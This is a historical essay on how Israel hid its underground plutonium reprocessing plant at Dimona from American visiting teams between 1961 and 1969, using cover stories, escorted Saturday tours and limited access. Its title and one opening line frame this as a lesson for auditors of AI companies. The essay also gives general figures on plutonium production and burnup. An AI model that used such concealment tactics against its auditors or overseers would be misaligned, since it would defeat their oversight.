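# How Israel hid plutonium reprocessing at Dimona from American visitors, and what it suggests about AI audits

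## Dimona, plutonium and the American visits

In the late 1950s Israel secretly began building the Negev Nuclear Research Center, with French help, in the desert near the town of Dimona. American intelligence identified the site only in late 1960. That December the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that Israel was building a research reactor to serve industry, agriculture, health and science. Between 1961 and 1969 the United States sent small teams of scientists to the site eight times to check this claim. None of them found a plant for reprocessing, which means chemically separating plutonium from used uranium reactor fuel. Dimona did have such a plant underground, reportedly on six levels beneath an ordinary-looking building. In *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, Cohen and Burr (2025) describe it as a deeper secret inside the secret of Dimona. Auditors of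 AI companies face a related difficulty, because the company they are auditing largely decides what they see.

### From uranium to plutonium

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily when a slow neutron hits it. A chain reaction in natural uranium needs a material that slows neutrons, and ordinary water absorbs too many of them. Heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, absorbs far fewer, so a country that has it can run a reactor without first building a plant to enrich uranium. Dimona's reactor used natural uranium and heavy water. *Visit to Israel by U.M. Staebler and J.W. Croach, Jr* (1961), the first American team's report, gave the reactor's design power as about 26 megawatts (MW) of heat. The team's hosts told them that Israel had chosen natural uranium so as to produce as much as possible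 within its own borders.

Some of the neutrons in such a reactor strike uranium-238 instead, and over the following days those atoms decay into plutonium-239, which can form the core of a bomb. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day (MWd) of heat, or one megawatt for a day, and in fresh fuel it leaves roughly a gram of plutonium. A 26 MW reactor running all year would therefore make about 9 kilograms of plutonium. American estimates from the time were similar. The National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified government papers, quotes a January 1963 intelligence estimate that Dimona at full capacity could supply one or two weapons a year.

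Burnup is the number of megawatt-days that a tonne of fuel has produced. As burnup rises, more of the plutonium-239 in the fuel absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and can start a weapon's chain reaction too early. A weapons program therefore takes its fuel out early, while a research or power program usually leaves it in to get the most out of it. In June 1963, State Department science officials wrote that the Dimona reactor would discharge its fuel every two years if it served only research, but about every six months if Israel wanted as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible.

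The 1965 team put the reactor's load at 8.35 tonnes of uranium, in a report that Brown (1965), an official of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), forwarded to Congress. By a rough calculation, if the reactor ran continuously at 26 MW, that load would reach about 570 megawatt-days (MWd) per tonne in six months and about 2,270 in two years. The next team heard that Israel was aiming for at least 1,200 MWd per tonne and preferably 3,000, and concluded in the AEC's *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1966) that plutonium from such fuel would not be "particularly useful for nuclear weapons". According to Cohen and Burr, Israel was in fact reprocessing the core every six months.

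Low burnup can mean either that a reactor has been idle or that its operators intend to remove the fuel early. To tell which, visitors also had to know how long each fuel element had spent in the core, where it went afterwards, and whether the power recorded in the logbook was accurate.

### Why reprocessing was the step that mattered

Plutonium can't be used in a weapon while it is still inside used fuel. After six months' burnup, each tonne of uranium contains about half a kilogram of plutonium, mixed with dangerously radioactive fission products. The team that visited in April 1967 calculated in its *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967) that the fuel in Dimona's storage pool held about 5.1 kilograms of plutonium and the fuel in the reactor about 6 more. That plutonium was only a research by-product unless someone could extract it for a bomb.

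Reprocessing extracts the plutonium by dissolving the fuel in acid and then using an organic solvent to separate the uranium and plutonium from the fission products, and then from each other. Because of the radiation, operators have to work by remote control behind thick shielding. They also need tanks for highly radioactive liquid waste and a laboratory that can analyse radioactive samples. The American teams looked for these signs. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner* (Cohen and Miller, 1994), Kintner, an AEC engineer who served on the last teams, went through these requirements to explain why he doubted that anyone could have hidden such a plant from him.

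A reactor has many peaceful uses, and Israel could say that the used fuel would go back to France. A plant able to process all of that fuel was much harder to explain, so American analysts treated it as the missing step between the reactor and a bomb. They believed that Israel had no such plant, would need a new political decision to build one, and would then take about two years to build it.

Israel admitted that it had planned a small reprocessing facility, the pilot plant, but a weapons program needed a far larger one. Staebler and Croach recorded the pilot plant's capacity as one kilogram of used fuel a day. If Israel emptied the reactor every six months, it would have nearly 17 tonnes of fuel to process each year. The pilot plant could have handled about 2 per cent of that, yielding some 200 grams of plutonium.

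### The French contracts

The reactor came from a nuclear agreement that France and Israel concluded in secret in 1957. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020), also by Avner Cohen and William Burr, Israel bought the reprocessing plant under a separate deal with the French company Saint-Gobain. The company continued the work after President Charles de Gaulle officially ended his government's part in the project in 1960.

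The separation of the two contracts probably helped to keep the secret. American officials who asked Paris about Dimona learned about the fuel. In 1963 CIA director John McCone told President John F. Kennedy that under the French-Israeli agreement France would keep the plutonium or the used fuel. That was reassuring to anyone who didn't know about the second contract, and very few people in France or Israel knew about it.

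French sources say the plant was completed around 1965 and handed over to Israel shortly afterwards. Israel reportedly began producing plutonium there in 1966. Israel has never confirmed these dates, though some retellings treat them as firm. The main French witness is Francis Perrin, who headed France's atomic energy authority from 1951 to 1970 and did not speak publicly until 1986. If the dates are right, the first four American teams walked above the plant while it was being built, and the last three, perhaps four, did so while it was operating.

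In 1967 the American team asked whether any French firm was designing a reprocessing plant for Israel, and specifically mentioned Saint-Gobain, which had designed the one at Dimona. The site's director, Joseph Tulipman, and the prime minister's representative, the physicist Amos de-Shalit, said no. Their answer may have been literally true, because the design work had ended long before.

### What Kennedy asked for and what he got

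The first two visits, in May 1961 and September 1962, each followed months of American requests, and neither came with a promise of another. By early 1963 Kennedy wanted regular visits. On 2 April his ambassador, Walworth Barbour, asked Ben-Gurion to accept qualified American scientists every six months, with full access to all parts of the facility and its instruments. Ben-Gurion replied with long letters about the Arab threat and Israel's need for security guarantees. On 27 May he accepted visits "such as have already taken place", but only from early 1964, when the reactor was due to start.

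A June 1963 memorandum in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program* lists the conditions under which American agencies could be "reasonably sure" of how Dimona was being used. The agencies wanted a visit in June or July 1963, another in June 1964 and one every six months after that. They also wanted enough time on site and access to every area, including any separation plant that Israel might have put elsewhere. The summer 1963 visit was important because radiation closes off parts of a reactor once it is running.

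Kennedy included this timetable in a letter of 15 June and warned that America's "commitment to and support of Israel" could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. Ben-Gurion resigned before Barbour could deliver the letter. Early in July Kennedy sent almost the same text to the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol. Some of Eshkol's advisers read it as an ultimatum.

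Eshkol took about seven weeks to answer. He agreed to a visit in late 1963, before the reactor started up, and suggested that the two governments could discuss another for mid-1964. He did not commit to visits twice a year, saying only that he was confident they would agree on a schedule. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pointed this out to Kennedy and in effect advised him to reply as if Eshkol had agreed. Kennedy did so, welcoming "regular visits" without mentioning the disagreement. The two governments therefore never settled how often the Americans could come. When the American press later reported one of the visits, Israeli officials told the news agency JTA that their government had not promised regular inspections (*Israel Confirms Inspection by U.S. Experts of Dimona Atomic Reactor*). This was misleading because Eshkol had accepted regular visits in principle, though he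 had never agreed to a timetable.

In practice the Americans came about once a year. The first team under the new arrangement arrived in January 1964, about three weeks after the date Israel gave for the reactor's start-up, so the look inside before start-up never happened. Eshkol then tried to put off the next visit until after the elections of November 1965. Under pressure he accepted January 1965, but he gave the team one day instead of the two Washington had requested, and he rejected Washington's proposed guidelines. With a year between visits, Israel could load fuel, irradiate it for six months and remove it without the Americans seeing any of this.

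The Americans came to Dimona as guests. American officials wrote "inspection" in their own papers but said "visit" to the Israelis to avoid offending them. In 1961 the Israelis said they would answer all questions but would not hand over documents or allow photographs. An escort officer from the Ministry of Defence stayed with the U.S. inspection team (1964) at all times, and the team dined with the site's director the night before the tour. By 1967 the Israelis said that the original agreement ruled out instruments and sampling as well as photographs.

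Five of the six visits whose exact dates are known fell on a Saturday, the Jewish sabbath, when most of the staff were at home. The 1965 team asked to start on Friday afternoon. Its escort officer doubted that he could get approval, because too many people would still be working there, and the team later heard that a Friday visit would mean telling many more people what it was for. For the Israelis, Saturday visits protected secrecy, but they also meant that the Americans saw the site without its usual staff and met mainly people management had chosen for the day.

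The AEC did not want to send its regular safeguards inspectors because it feared other countries would take them for spies. The AEC official Algie Wells proposed sending other technical experts instead. He acknowledged that without access to the internal records they could not do materials accounting, so their visits "would not provide assurance" that Israel was not using the material for military purposes. Later teams still tried to draw up a material balance by checking that all the uranium Dimona had received was in stock, in use or in waste.

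### The eight visits

Most of the details below come from the teams' own reports. Those for 1962 come from Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*. Those for the last two visits come from Kintner's interview, in which Marvin Miller cited diplomatic cables for the 1969 names, and from George Washington University's *Americans Visit Dimona*, which gives the month of the final visit.

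| Date | Team | Time on site |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 20 May 1961 | Ulysses Staebler (AEC), Jesse Croach (DuPont) | From about 11 a.m.; end not recorded |
| Wednesday 26 September 1962 | Thomas Haycock and Staebler (AEC) | 40 to 45 minutes |
| Saturday 18 January 1964 | Staebler, Clyde McClelland (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency), Richard Cook (American Machine and Foundry) | Over 11 hours |
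| Saturday 30 January 1965 | Staebler, McClelland, Floyd Culler (Oak Ridge National Laboratory) | About 10½ hours |
| Saturday 2 April 1966 | Three members, not named in the report | 10¾ hours |
| Saturday 22 April 1967 | Not named in the preliminary report; two had been before | Not recorded |
| 1968, exact date not given | Edwin Kintner (AEC), George Pleat; also Culler, as Kintner remembered it | "A full day" |
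| July 1969 | Kintner, Pleat, Edward Nicholson (Oak Ridge) | "A full day" |

Published counts of the visits differ. In their 2025 article, Cohen and Burr count eight, seven of them after the 1963 agreement. The total matches the dates, but two visits came before the agreement and six after it. Their 2019 commentary for the National Security Archive correctly gives six annual visits from 1964 to 1969. In 2020 they wrote of nine teams without explaining the ninth, which may have been a 1961 tour by the physicists Eugene Wigner and Isidor Rabi. Cohen mentioned that tour to Kintner and described it as more political than technical.

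### Where the evidence comes from

The public can now read the team reports for 1961, 1964, 1965 and 1966, and a preliminary one for 1967. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) announced the release of 20 documents, including the reports for 1965 to 1967. The full 1967 report is still secret, and the Department of Energy could not find the one for 1962. Team members wrote these reports within weeks of leaving Israel, so the reports are the best evidence for what the Israelis told and showed them, but poor evidence for what the Israelis hid, since the teams did not know what that was.

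Diplomatic cables and intelligence estimates cover the bargaining over visit dates and the doubts in Washington. Much less has come out on the Israeli side, but some official papers that became available by accident record Eshkol telling colleagues how much he feared the Americans would discover the reprocessing plant.

The public first learned of the underground plant in October 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, gave the London *Sunday Times* his account and some sixty photographs. Stories about how Israel disguised the site during the visits come largely from journalists, notably Seymour Hersh, and from anonymous sources. Miller told Kintner that French, Israeli and American sources supported these stories, but he did not name the sources.

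The interviews took place decades after the events. Kintner believed that his teams were the first Americans to enter Dimona, but others had done so seven years earlier. He remembered Culler being on both of his trips and did not remember Nicholson, whom the cables list for 1969. He also described carrying a Geiger counter into a waste tank, although the Israelis had told the 1967 team that instruments were against the rules. Perhaps they had relaxed the rule by then, or perhaps he misremembered. He is a better witness to his own state of mind. When he was told in 1994 that the plant had been running during both of his visits, he said it was hard to accept that he had missed it "right under our noses".

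## The first cover stories and the visits of 1961 and 1962

Between October 1959 and November 1960, Israeli officials gave Americans six different descriptions of the building site near Dimona. *A Catalog of Replies Regarding the Reactor* (Williams, 1961) lists most of them. Williams wrote it soon after leaving his post as second-in-command at the American embassy in Tel Aviv. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) adds the flight of February 1960 and the agricultural station.

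| Date | Who gave the description | Who heard it | What the site was supposed to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| About October 1959 | Eliezer Preminger, Ministry of Development | Jack Haggerty, head of the American aid mission | A military installation |
| February 1960 | Addy Cohen, Finance Ministry | American officials on a helicopter flight | A textile plant |
| May 1960 | A Finance Ministry official, probably Cohen | American officials on a similar flight | A textile plant |
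| August and September 1960, three times | An Israeli foreign liaison officer | American military attachés | A metallurgical research installation; once also a meteorological one |
| September 1960 | Addy Cohen | Ambassador Ogden Reid's party, in a helicopter | A textile plant |
| November 1960 | Israeli hosts, not named | Henry Gomberg, University of Michigan | An agricultural experiment station |
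| Late November 1960 | Ernst Bergmann, chairman of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | Ambassador Reid | Part of a research program and a new university |

### Improvised and prepared answers

Addy Cohen, who dealt with the American embassy on foreign aid, said in 2015 that he had made up the textile plant on the spot. He recalled that Reid's question caught him unprepared as they flew well north of the site. He thought of an architect in his wife's family who had designed a textile plant at Dimona, and "ad libbed". The records from 1960 don't quite fit his account. If Cohen had already given the same answer in February and perhaps in May, he was not improvising on the flight with Reid in September. He also told Williams that December that he had said it "because that was our story at the time", which suggests that his colleagues were using it too. Perhaps he invented the story on an earlier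 flight, kept using it, and half a century later remembered the flight with Reid as the first time he told it.

The liaison officer's answers look more like an agreed line, since the attachés heard about metallurgical research on three occasions. Gomberg, a nuclear engineer whom the Israelis had invited to advise on training, thought his hosts were "thoroughly briefed to restrict their discussion within security bounds". But someone at the Weizmann Institute of Science mentioned that staff there expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium, which upset Gomberg's guide. Gomberg reported all this in Washington on 1 December 1960. The online summary of the resulting State Department memo, *Memo Regarding Visit to Suspected Israeli Nuclear Installation* (1960), attributes the trip to a Mr Farley, but Cohen and Burr say it was Gomberg's.

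Several of the stories were partly true. There was a textile plant and a meteorological station near Dimona, and Ben-Gurion did want a university at Beersheba with links to the nuclear centre. One Israeli denial was entirely true. In August 1960 the American naval attaché, Captain Kittredge, heard of a reactor southwest of Beersheba, although Dimona is to the southeast. He found the town of Beit Eshel on his map and asked to visit the reactor there. The liaison office replied that Beit Eshel had no reactor.

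The stories conflicted, however. In the late summer of 1960 the attachés were hearing about metallurgy and the ambassador about textiles. Anyone who compared them would have become suspicious, but Williams drew up his list only after the secret was out. Preminger had told Haggerty to have the military attaché ask the Israeli army about the site, which Williams called "the most honest answer we got". Haggerty apparently forgot the conversation.

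American carelessness probably protected Dimona more than the cover stories did. Norway's foreign ministry told an Atomic Energy Commission official in June 1959 that Norway had agreed to sell Israel heavy water, but no senior American official saw the memo about it until December 1960. The intelligence agencies' own review concluded in January 1961 that they could have understood at least a year earlier what Israel was doing if they had properly interpreted the information they already had.

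### The Knesset statement

By the end of 1960 the embassy had heard from an American contractor that the French were building a reactor near Beersheba, and British and American attachés had photographed the site. It had a visible dome, which textile plants do not have. On 9 December the secretary of state, Christian Herter, showed the photographs to Israel's ambassador, Avraham Harman, who said he knew nothing about the project.

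Harman came back on 20 December with a full account. He said Israel was building a 24 MW reactor to develop scientific knowledge for industry, agriculture and medicine, as a step towards power reactors of its own. He said the reactor would take three or four years to finish and had nothing to do with weapons. The next day Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, much the same in reply to a question from a member of his own party. According to JTA's *Ben-gurion Reports on New Atomic Reactor; Stresses Peaceful Purposes* (1960), he also promised to open the finished reactor to foreign students.

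This story lasted far longer than the claim that Dimona was a textile plant because it was consistent with everything an outsider could photograph. It accounted for the dome and the French engineers, and it explained the earlier secrecy as a way to protect foreign suppliers from an Arab boycott. The reactor's purpose and the existence of the reprocessing plant remained hidden, and a photograph of the dome could not reveal either. Disproving the story would have required the contracts, the fuel records or access to the right building. Ben-Gurion's successor, Eshkol, was still using it in May 1964, when he told the Knesset that he could "only repeat" the 1960 statement (Eshkol, 1964, *Israel's Position on the Middle East Arms Race*).

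Cohen and Burr say Ben-Gurion chose "the path of ambiguity and concealment". They reconstructed his reasoning from what he and other officials told outsiders, because the records of internal Israeli discussions are still closed.

The story was less consistent in conversation. When Reid saw Ben-Gurion on 24 December, the prime minister spoke of the Negev's need for electric power, then conceded that the reactor would not produce any. He said that when the time came Israel would not be "behind any power in the world" on safeguards for plutonium. Less than two weeks later he rejected international safeguards "until all reactors are treated as equals" and added that, "as far as we know", France required Israel to return the plutonium.

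### What the early stories cost in credibility

American officials were angrier about how Israel had answered their questions than about the reactor. G. Lewis Jones, the assistant secretary of state responsible for the region, wrote to Reid that many in Washington had the impression that "the Israelis have inexcusably duped us". Allen Dulles, the CIA director, complained that Israel had "by no means come clean". Even someone close to Ben-Gurion told the Canadian ambassador that the secrecy had been "a stupid mistake".

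On 31 December 1960, the State Department told Reid that no interested agency considered Ben-Gurion's statements satisfactory (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Israel*). It complained of a "clearly apparent lack of candor" and gave Reid further questions for Ben-Gurion, including what would happen to the plutonium and whether outside scientists could visit.

In public the department was much milder and welcomed Israel's assurances. It considered using economic aid as pressure but apparently never did. Addy Cohen suspected that displeasure over the reactor was holding up an agreement on food aid. Officials on a White House coordinating board had agreed to delay a development loan, but the lending agency approved it anyway. The surviving papers don't show that Israel lost any money over the stories.

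Before December 1960, a denial from an Israeli official had usually ended American questions, but afterwards even satisfactory answers did not. In the Jewish Virtual Library's *Memorandum on Israel's Claims Regarding Nuclear Activities* (1961), Dean Rusk, Kennedy's new secretary of state, wrote that the Israeli and French assurances "appear to be satisfactory", but he also told Kennedy that intelligence agencies would keep watching and that he wanted a qualified scientist to see the site.

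The form of that check still suited Israel. President Dwight Eisenhower had wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, to inspect Dimona. Ben-Gurion refused but was willing to consider visitors from "friendly powers", who would have no legal rights there. Secrecy had also already given Israel time to build. Cohen and Burr argue that if Washington had found the site a year or two earlier, it might have persuaded France and Norway to stop supplying a project that was still fragile. Nobody can test that, but construction was well under way by the time the Americans began asking serious questions.

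### Arranging the first visit

Kennedy took office in January 1961 and soon began asking for a visit. Harman replied that a political crisis was occupying the Israeli government, and for two months State Department officials raised the matter about once a week. Cohen and Burr suspect that Ben-Gurion, who had resigned but stayed on as caretaker prime minister, exaggerated the crisis or even manufactured it to gain time. In April he agreed to a visit. According to his diary, a White House adviser and a Democratic fundraiser convinced him that he could meet Kennedy if he allowed it, and that the meeting might save the project.

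Israel wanted the scientists to come after that meeting, but the White House insisted that they come before it. Israel also demanded complete secrecy. A State Department telegram in the National Security Archive collection shows that officials doubted the "feasibility or wisdom" of these ground rules, and Jones pointed out that extreme secrecy was an odd way to prove a reactor was an ordinary civilian one. The officials still accepted most of the rules. Strong (1961), in *Suggested Points to be Made to U.S. Scientists*, listed what the two scientists should be told before leaving. They were to have no contact with the American embassy in Tel Aviv except in an emergency, and their first impressions had to reach Washington by 25 May, five days after they saw Dimona.

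### Staebler and Croach at Dimona

The two scientists, Staebler and the heavy-water expert Croach, landed on 17 May. Their hosts met them at the aircraft and put them up at a resort hotel away from Tel Aviv, in rooms booked under their escort's name. On the second day they asked whether they would meet Bergmann. The Israelis said that he was a public figure and a meeting might attract attention, but that they could arrange one if the visitors really wanted it. Staebler and Croach did not pursue it. Bergmann had a reputation among Israelis for being careless with secrets, which may have been another reason to keep him away from the visitors.

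At Dimona on Saturday 20 May, the site's director, Manes Pratt, told the American visitors how the project had begun. He said that in 1957 Prime Minister Ben-Gurion had appointed a committee of three (Pratt himself, Bergmann and the chemist Israel Dostrovsky) to plan a five-year nuclear program. They had considered a power station with two reactors, each producing 70 MW of electricity, but found it too expensive. They decided that a research reactor would give Israeli engineers experience of nearly all the same problems for less money. The committee reported in mid-1958, Ben-Gurion approved the plan by the end of that year, and construction began in 1959.

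It was a believable account of how a small country might choose its first large reactor. But Shimon Peres, then director general of the Ministry of Defence, had signed the Dimona agreement in Paris in October 1957, months before the committee reported. Cohen and Burr add that Peres had hardly consulted Bergmann's commission. The two Americans could not have learned this from what they saw at Dimona.

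Pratt's staff also said that the design owed much to EL-3, a French research reactor at Saclay near Paris, and that the French had done the nuclear calculations. The comparison with EL-3 was fair about the type of reactor, since both used heavy water, but less fair about its purpose. France had first planned to supply a reactor like EL-3, but in 1957 Israel obtained a much larger one, on the scale of the plutonium-producing G-1 at Marcoule. In December 1960 the French foreign minister had described Dimona to Herter as a "replica" of the Marcoule plant.

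Most of the site was unfinished. The reactor building had barely reached its full outline, and the exhaust stack, eventually about 100 metres high, was only just above the ground. The reactor vessel was proving difficult to weld, and the Israelis did not expect it at the site for about another year. The visitors saw technical equipment running in only one laboratory, where metallurgists were practising with uranium fuel. The only deep excavations they described were for waste tanks behind the disposal building. There was not yet any fuel to count or any operating records to check, so they had to judge Israel's plans mainly from drawings and from what Pratt's staff told them.

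### The pilot plant

The Israelis acknowledged their interest in plutonium. They showed the visitors plans for a pilot plant that would reprocess fuel using Purex, the standard solvent process. They said their engineers needed practice at reprocessing because sending used fuel abroad would be impractical in the long run for a country with nuclear power stations. They also said they wanted enough plutonium to test as fuel for power reactors.

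The first reason was hard to reconcile with Ben-Gurion's statement to Reid in January that the plutonium would go back to France. If Israel expected to return the plutonium, it had little need to learn how to separate it, at least for this reactor.

But the size of the pilot plant was reassuring. Staebler and Croach worked out that it could keep up with the reactor only if the fuel reached an average burnup of 26,000 megawatt-days per tonne, because the reactor would produce 26 megawatt-days of heat a day and the plant would process one kilogram of fuel a day. Natural uranium fuel cannot get near that burnup, so the plant was fit only for experiments. By admitting to the pilot plant, the Israelis could explain why they had people trained in reprocessing without revealing the plant that would do most of the reprocessing.

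The scientists also wrote in their report that, after some operating experience, changes to the design might raise the reactor's power "by a factor of the order of two". This would have roughly doubled its plutonium output, to about 18 kilograms a year. Cohen and Burr believe the Israelis had volunteered this information and that the visitors should perhaps have taken it as a warning. Staebler and Croach commented only that cautious design was understandable in a project of this type.

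### Why they believed what they heard

On 25 May the two men told the State Department that they were "satisfied that nothing was concealed from them". According to the memo sent to the White House the next day, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *U.S. Scientists' Visit to Israel's Dimona Reactor* (1961), they found that the reactor matched the size and character Israel had described. Like any reactor of its kind, it would eventually make small amounts of plutonium suitable for weapons, but they had seen no evidence that the Israelis had weapons in mind. They regretted the secrecy but found it understandable, given the Arab boycott and the site's closeness to the border, and they thought a second visit could wait a year.

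All of this was a reasonable description of what they had seen. But a day's tour of a building site, with most of the staff at home, was not enough to satisfy them that nothing was concealed. They might also have pursued a discrepancy in the cost. They valued the reactor and its supporting buildings at about $35 million by American standards, whereas Eisenhower had spoken in December of evidence that the project would cost between $100 million and $200 million. The gap proved nothing, because the higher figures were rough and other American estimates were much lower, but it was a reason to ask what else the money was for.

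American intelligence analysts remained skeptical. An intelligence report of December 1960 had already mentioned a separation plant at Dimona, and in October 1961 the agencies estimated that Israel might have decided to build nuclear weapons.

### Ben-Gurion's remark to Kennedy

The favourable report allowed the two leaders to meet at the Waldorf Astoria in New York on 30 May. Ben-Gurion repeated that Dimona was for peaceful development, then spoke "rapidly and in a low voice", according to the American note-taker, Phillips Talbot, who missed some of the words. Talbot wrote in his draft that he thought Ben-Gurion had mentioned a "pilot plant for plutonium separation which is needed for atomic power", to come perhaps three or four years later. He also thought he had heard Ben-Gurion say that there was "no intention to develop weapons capacity now". The final American record kept a sentence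 on plutonium but left out the words "pilot" and "weapons capacity".

Harman's Israeli minutes, which Cohen and Burr compare with the American versions, are less ambiguous. They record Ben-Gurion saying that after three or four years "we shall have a pilot plant for separation". He also says that the purposes are peaceful "for the time being" and that what follows will depend on events in the Middle East.

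Ben-Gurion told Kennedy, in a mumble, that Israel might separate plutonium and might one day change its mind about weapons. Days later Talbot and a White House adviser were still trying to work out what he had said about plutonium, and an official who checked the record thought Ben-Gurion might have been keeping Israel's options open. In later years the Israelis told American teams that they had postponed the pilot plant.

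Kennedy wanted to pass on the scientists' findings, and Ben-Gurion did not object. In June, American embassies told governments in the region that the scientists had found no evidence of preparations for nuclear weapons.

### The detour of September 1962

For the next visit, the State Department hoped to send scientists from a neutral country so that the United States would not be the only guarantor of Israel's intentions. Sweden showed only faint interest, so the Americans had to go themselves. Washington needed a visit for diplomatic reasons, regardless of what its scientists might learn. According to a June 1962 memo in the National Security Archive collection, the Americans had told Arab ambassadors after the first visit to expect another in about a year, and that year had passed.

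Talbot, by now the assistant secretary for the region, asked Harman for a second visit on 22 June. He told Harman that the first visit had removed the reactor as a "political irritant", according to the State Department's *A Second Visit by Scientists to Israel's Dimona Reactor* (1962). Talbot got no answer and asked again on 14 September. Harman said nobody could decide until Ben-Gurion returned from a trip to Europe.

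Later that month Staebler and another AEC scientist, Thomas Haycock, came to Israel to inspect the small American-supplied reactor at Soreq. Their host, the physicist Yuval Ne'eman, took them on a trip to the Dead Sea on 26 September. As they passed Dimona on the way back, he suggested stopping to greet the director, whom Staebler had met the year before. The director was out, so the chief engineers showed them round the reactor.

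*Second Inspection of Israel's Dimona Reactor* (Davies, 1962), a State Department memo written three months afterwards, is the American record of the episode. Cohen and Burr, who describe its contents, say the tour lasted 40 minutes. Barbour, the American ambassador, wrote of "no more than forty five minutes". The visitors did not see the whole installation or enter every building they passed, and they were not sure whether they were inspectors or their host's guests. The Israelis offered to let them return the next morning, but the visitors declined because it would have delayed their departure by four days.

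In the 1990s Ne'eman told Avner Cohen that he had planned the episode as a "trick" to satisfy the Americans without giving them a proper visit. He may have enjoyed telling the story, and no known Israeli document confirms it. But the 1962 memo matches his account of the Dead Sea trip and the sudden suggestion in the car, and the timing suited Israel well.

Staebler and Haycock considered the visit satisfactory because it confirmed that Dimona had a research reactor and not a production reactor. This was weak reassurance, because the same reactor could do either job, depending on how long its operators left the fuel inside, and in September 1962 it had not yet started up. A senior CIA official said the visit had left "certain basic intelligence requirements" unmet. Officials also noticed that the 1961 and 1962 reports gave different uses for some of the equipment. But some took the offer of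 a second day as a sign that the Israelis were not being deceptive.

The doubts stayed inside the government. During the Cuban missile crisis in October, American diplomats told Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the visit had confirmed Israel's statements. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1962), a British diplomat heard on 23 October that the "recent brief visit" had found no sign of preparation for weapons production, and he had no questions.

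On 31 October Rusk sent instructions to embassies, published as the State Department's *Scientists Find No Evidence of Nuclear Weapons at Dimona Reactor* (1962). He wrote that the scientists' observations in 1961 "tended support" Israel's assurances, and that the new observations "again confirm" that the reactor was for peaceful purposes only. Rusk drew a firmer conclusion from the second visit even though it was much shorter than the first, and he did not mention its length. If the press found out, spokesmen were to say that two scientists already in Israel on other business had had an opportunity to see Dimona.

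This also made it harder for American officials to argue that the visit had not counted. Ne'eman recalled telling them "you just did it" when they kept asking for a proper one.

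## The 1964 visit and the reprocessing room filled with crates

Staebler returned to Dimona on Saturday 18 January 1964 with two new colleagues, McClelland and Cook, and this time stayed more than eleven hours. Most of the centre was finished or close to it. The Israelis showed the team the room set aside for the pilot plant and said they had postponed the plant indefinitely, although the underground plant was already under construction.

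### Eleven hours under escort

The U.S. inspection team's *Report of Visit to Israeli Atomic Energy Installations* (1964) describes the trip almost hour by hour. Moshe Gilboa, the escort officer, and Ephraim Katchalski, the prime minister's scientific adviser, met the Americans at the airport on Thursday evening and led them in through a side entrance. At dinner the Americans met physicists from the Weizmann Institute, who had heard only that a scientific delegation was touring the area. Katchalski asked the team to save its questions about Dimona for the staff there. The Americans therefore couldn't compare what Pratt, the site's director, told them with what other Israeli scientists knew.

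On Friday evening Pratt and his wife gave a dinner, where the visitors learned that they had missed the reactor's start-up on 26 December. None of them commented on the news at the time, and they wrote afterwards that it "did not significantly impair inspection".

The next morning floodwater on the road delayed the Americans by ten minutes. Pratt had brought in three or four dozen staff for the day. Katchalski refused to allow photographs, saying they might fall into Egyptian hands. The Americans asked for a copy of the large site map on Pratt's office wall, and Pratt said their government would have to ask Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. One of the Americans then copied the map by hand in front of everyone. Nobody objected, and the official in charge of site coordination laughed and pointed out that north on the map was not true north. Presumably the Israelis didn't mind the Americans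 having the information on it.

Everywhere they went, the three visitors had five Israeli escorts: Pratt, Katchalski, Gilboa, the coordinator and a public relations man. Two or three scientists joined them in each building, which crowded the narrow corridors. The visitors still thought three was the right number of inspectors. A lone inspector would have had the same escort and little chance to question anyone independently, whereas three could put the same question to different staff without seeming rude.

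By the time the team reached the metallurgy laboratories, they clearly wouldn't finish before dark, so they sped up. They went through the section for analysing radioactive samples on what they called "one of the fastest trips in the visit". The rush was unfortunate because later teams treated the lack of a suitable laboratory for this work as evidence that Dimona had no reprocessing plant. At about seven in the evening they reached the technology building, where Israel intended to make reactor fuel. It had no electricity, so they examined lathes and furnaces by flashlight. Pratt had made it clear late in the day that they could not come back on Sunday.

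### What they did not enter

The team listed most of the places it had missed at the end of its account of the day, and mentioned a few others along the way:

- about ten warehouses and garages, some of them unfinished;
- the medical centre, also unfinished;
- the laundry and the service building;
- the hostel, which housed the theoretical physicists and a small computer;
- probably a large part of the technology building;
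- the weather station in the decontamination and filtration building;
- a glass workshop, and an area where operators learned to use remote manipulators.

Most of these were probably unremarkable, but the training area might have been worth a look. Dimona was to have three hot cells, shielded compartments where staff handle highly radioactive material by remote control. The number of trainees might have indicated whether Israel was preparing to run only those three or something bigger.

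The team wrote that even with two full days, nobody should assume that three visitors "without police powers" could detect skilfully concealed facilities. It suggested asking for two Saturdays in a row next time. It also considered sending several teams at once, but thought the Israelis might play one team off against another. Several teams would have made it hard for Pratt to hide from his own employees that the visit was an inspection.

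The same report also contained the team's unanimous view that its conclusions were "a valid reflection" of what Dimona could do at the time. The Atomic Energy Commission passed on the confident part of the report. It told the U.S. Intelligence Board that the team believed "all significant facilities at this site were inspected" (Cohen and Burr, 2021, *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*). That was defensible only if "significant" meant significant among the facilities the team knew about. Because the team found no reprocessing plant, it inferred that Israel, without outside help, would need two or three years to produce a bomb after deciding to build one.

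### The postponed pilot plant

Staebler had known about the pilot plant since 1961. The site plan that Staebler and Croach attached to their report showed it alongside the decontamination and filtration equipment. When the Israelis went through the status of each building in 1964, they described the pilot plant as "postponed indefinitely".

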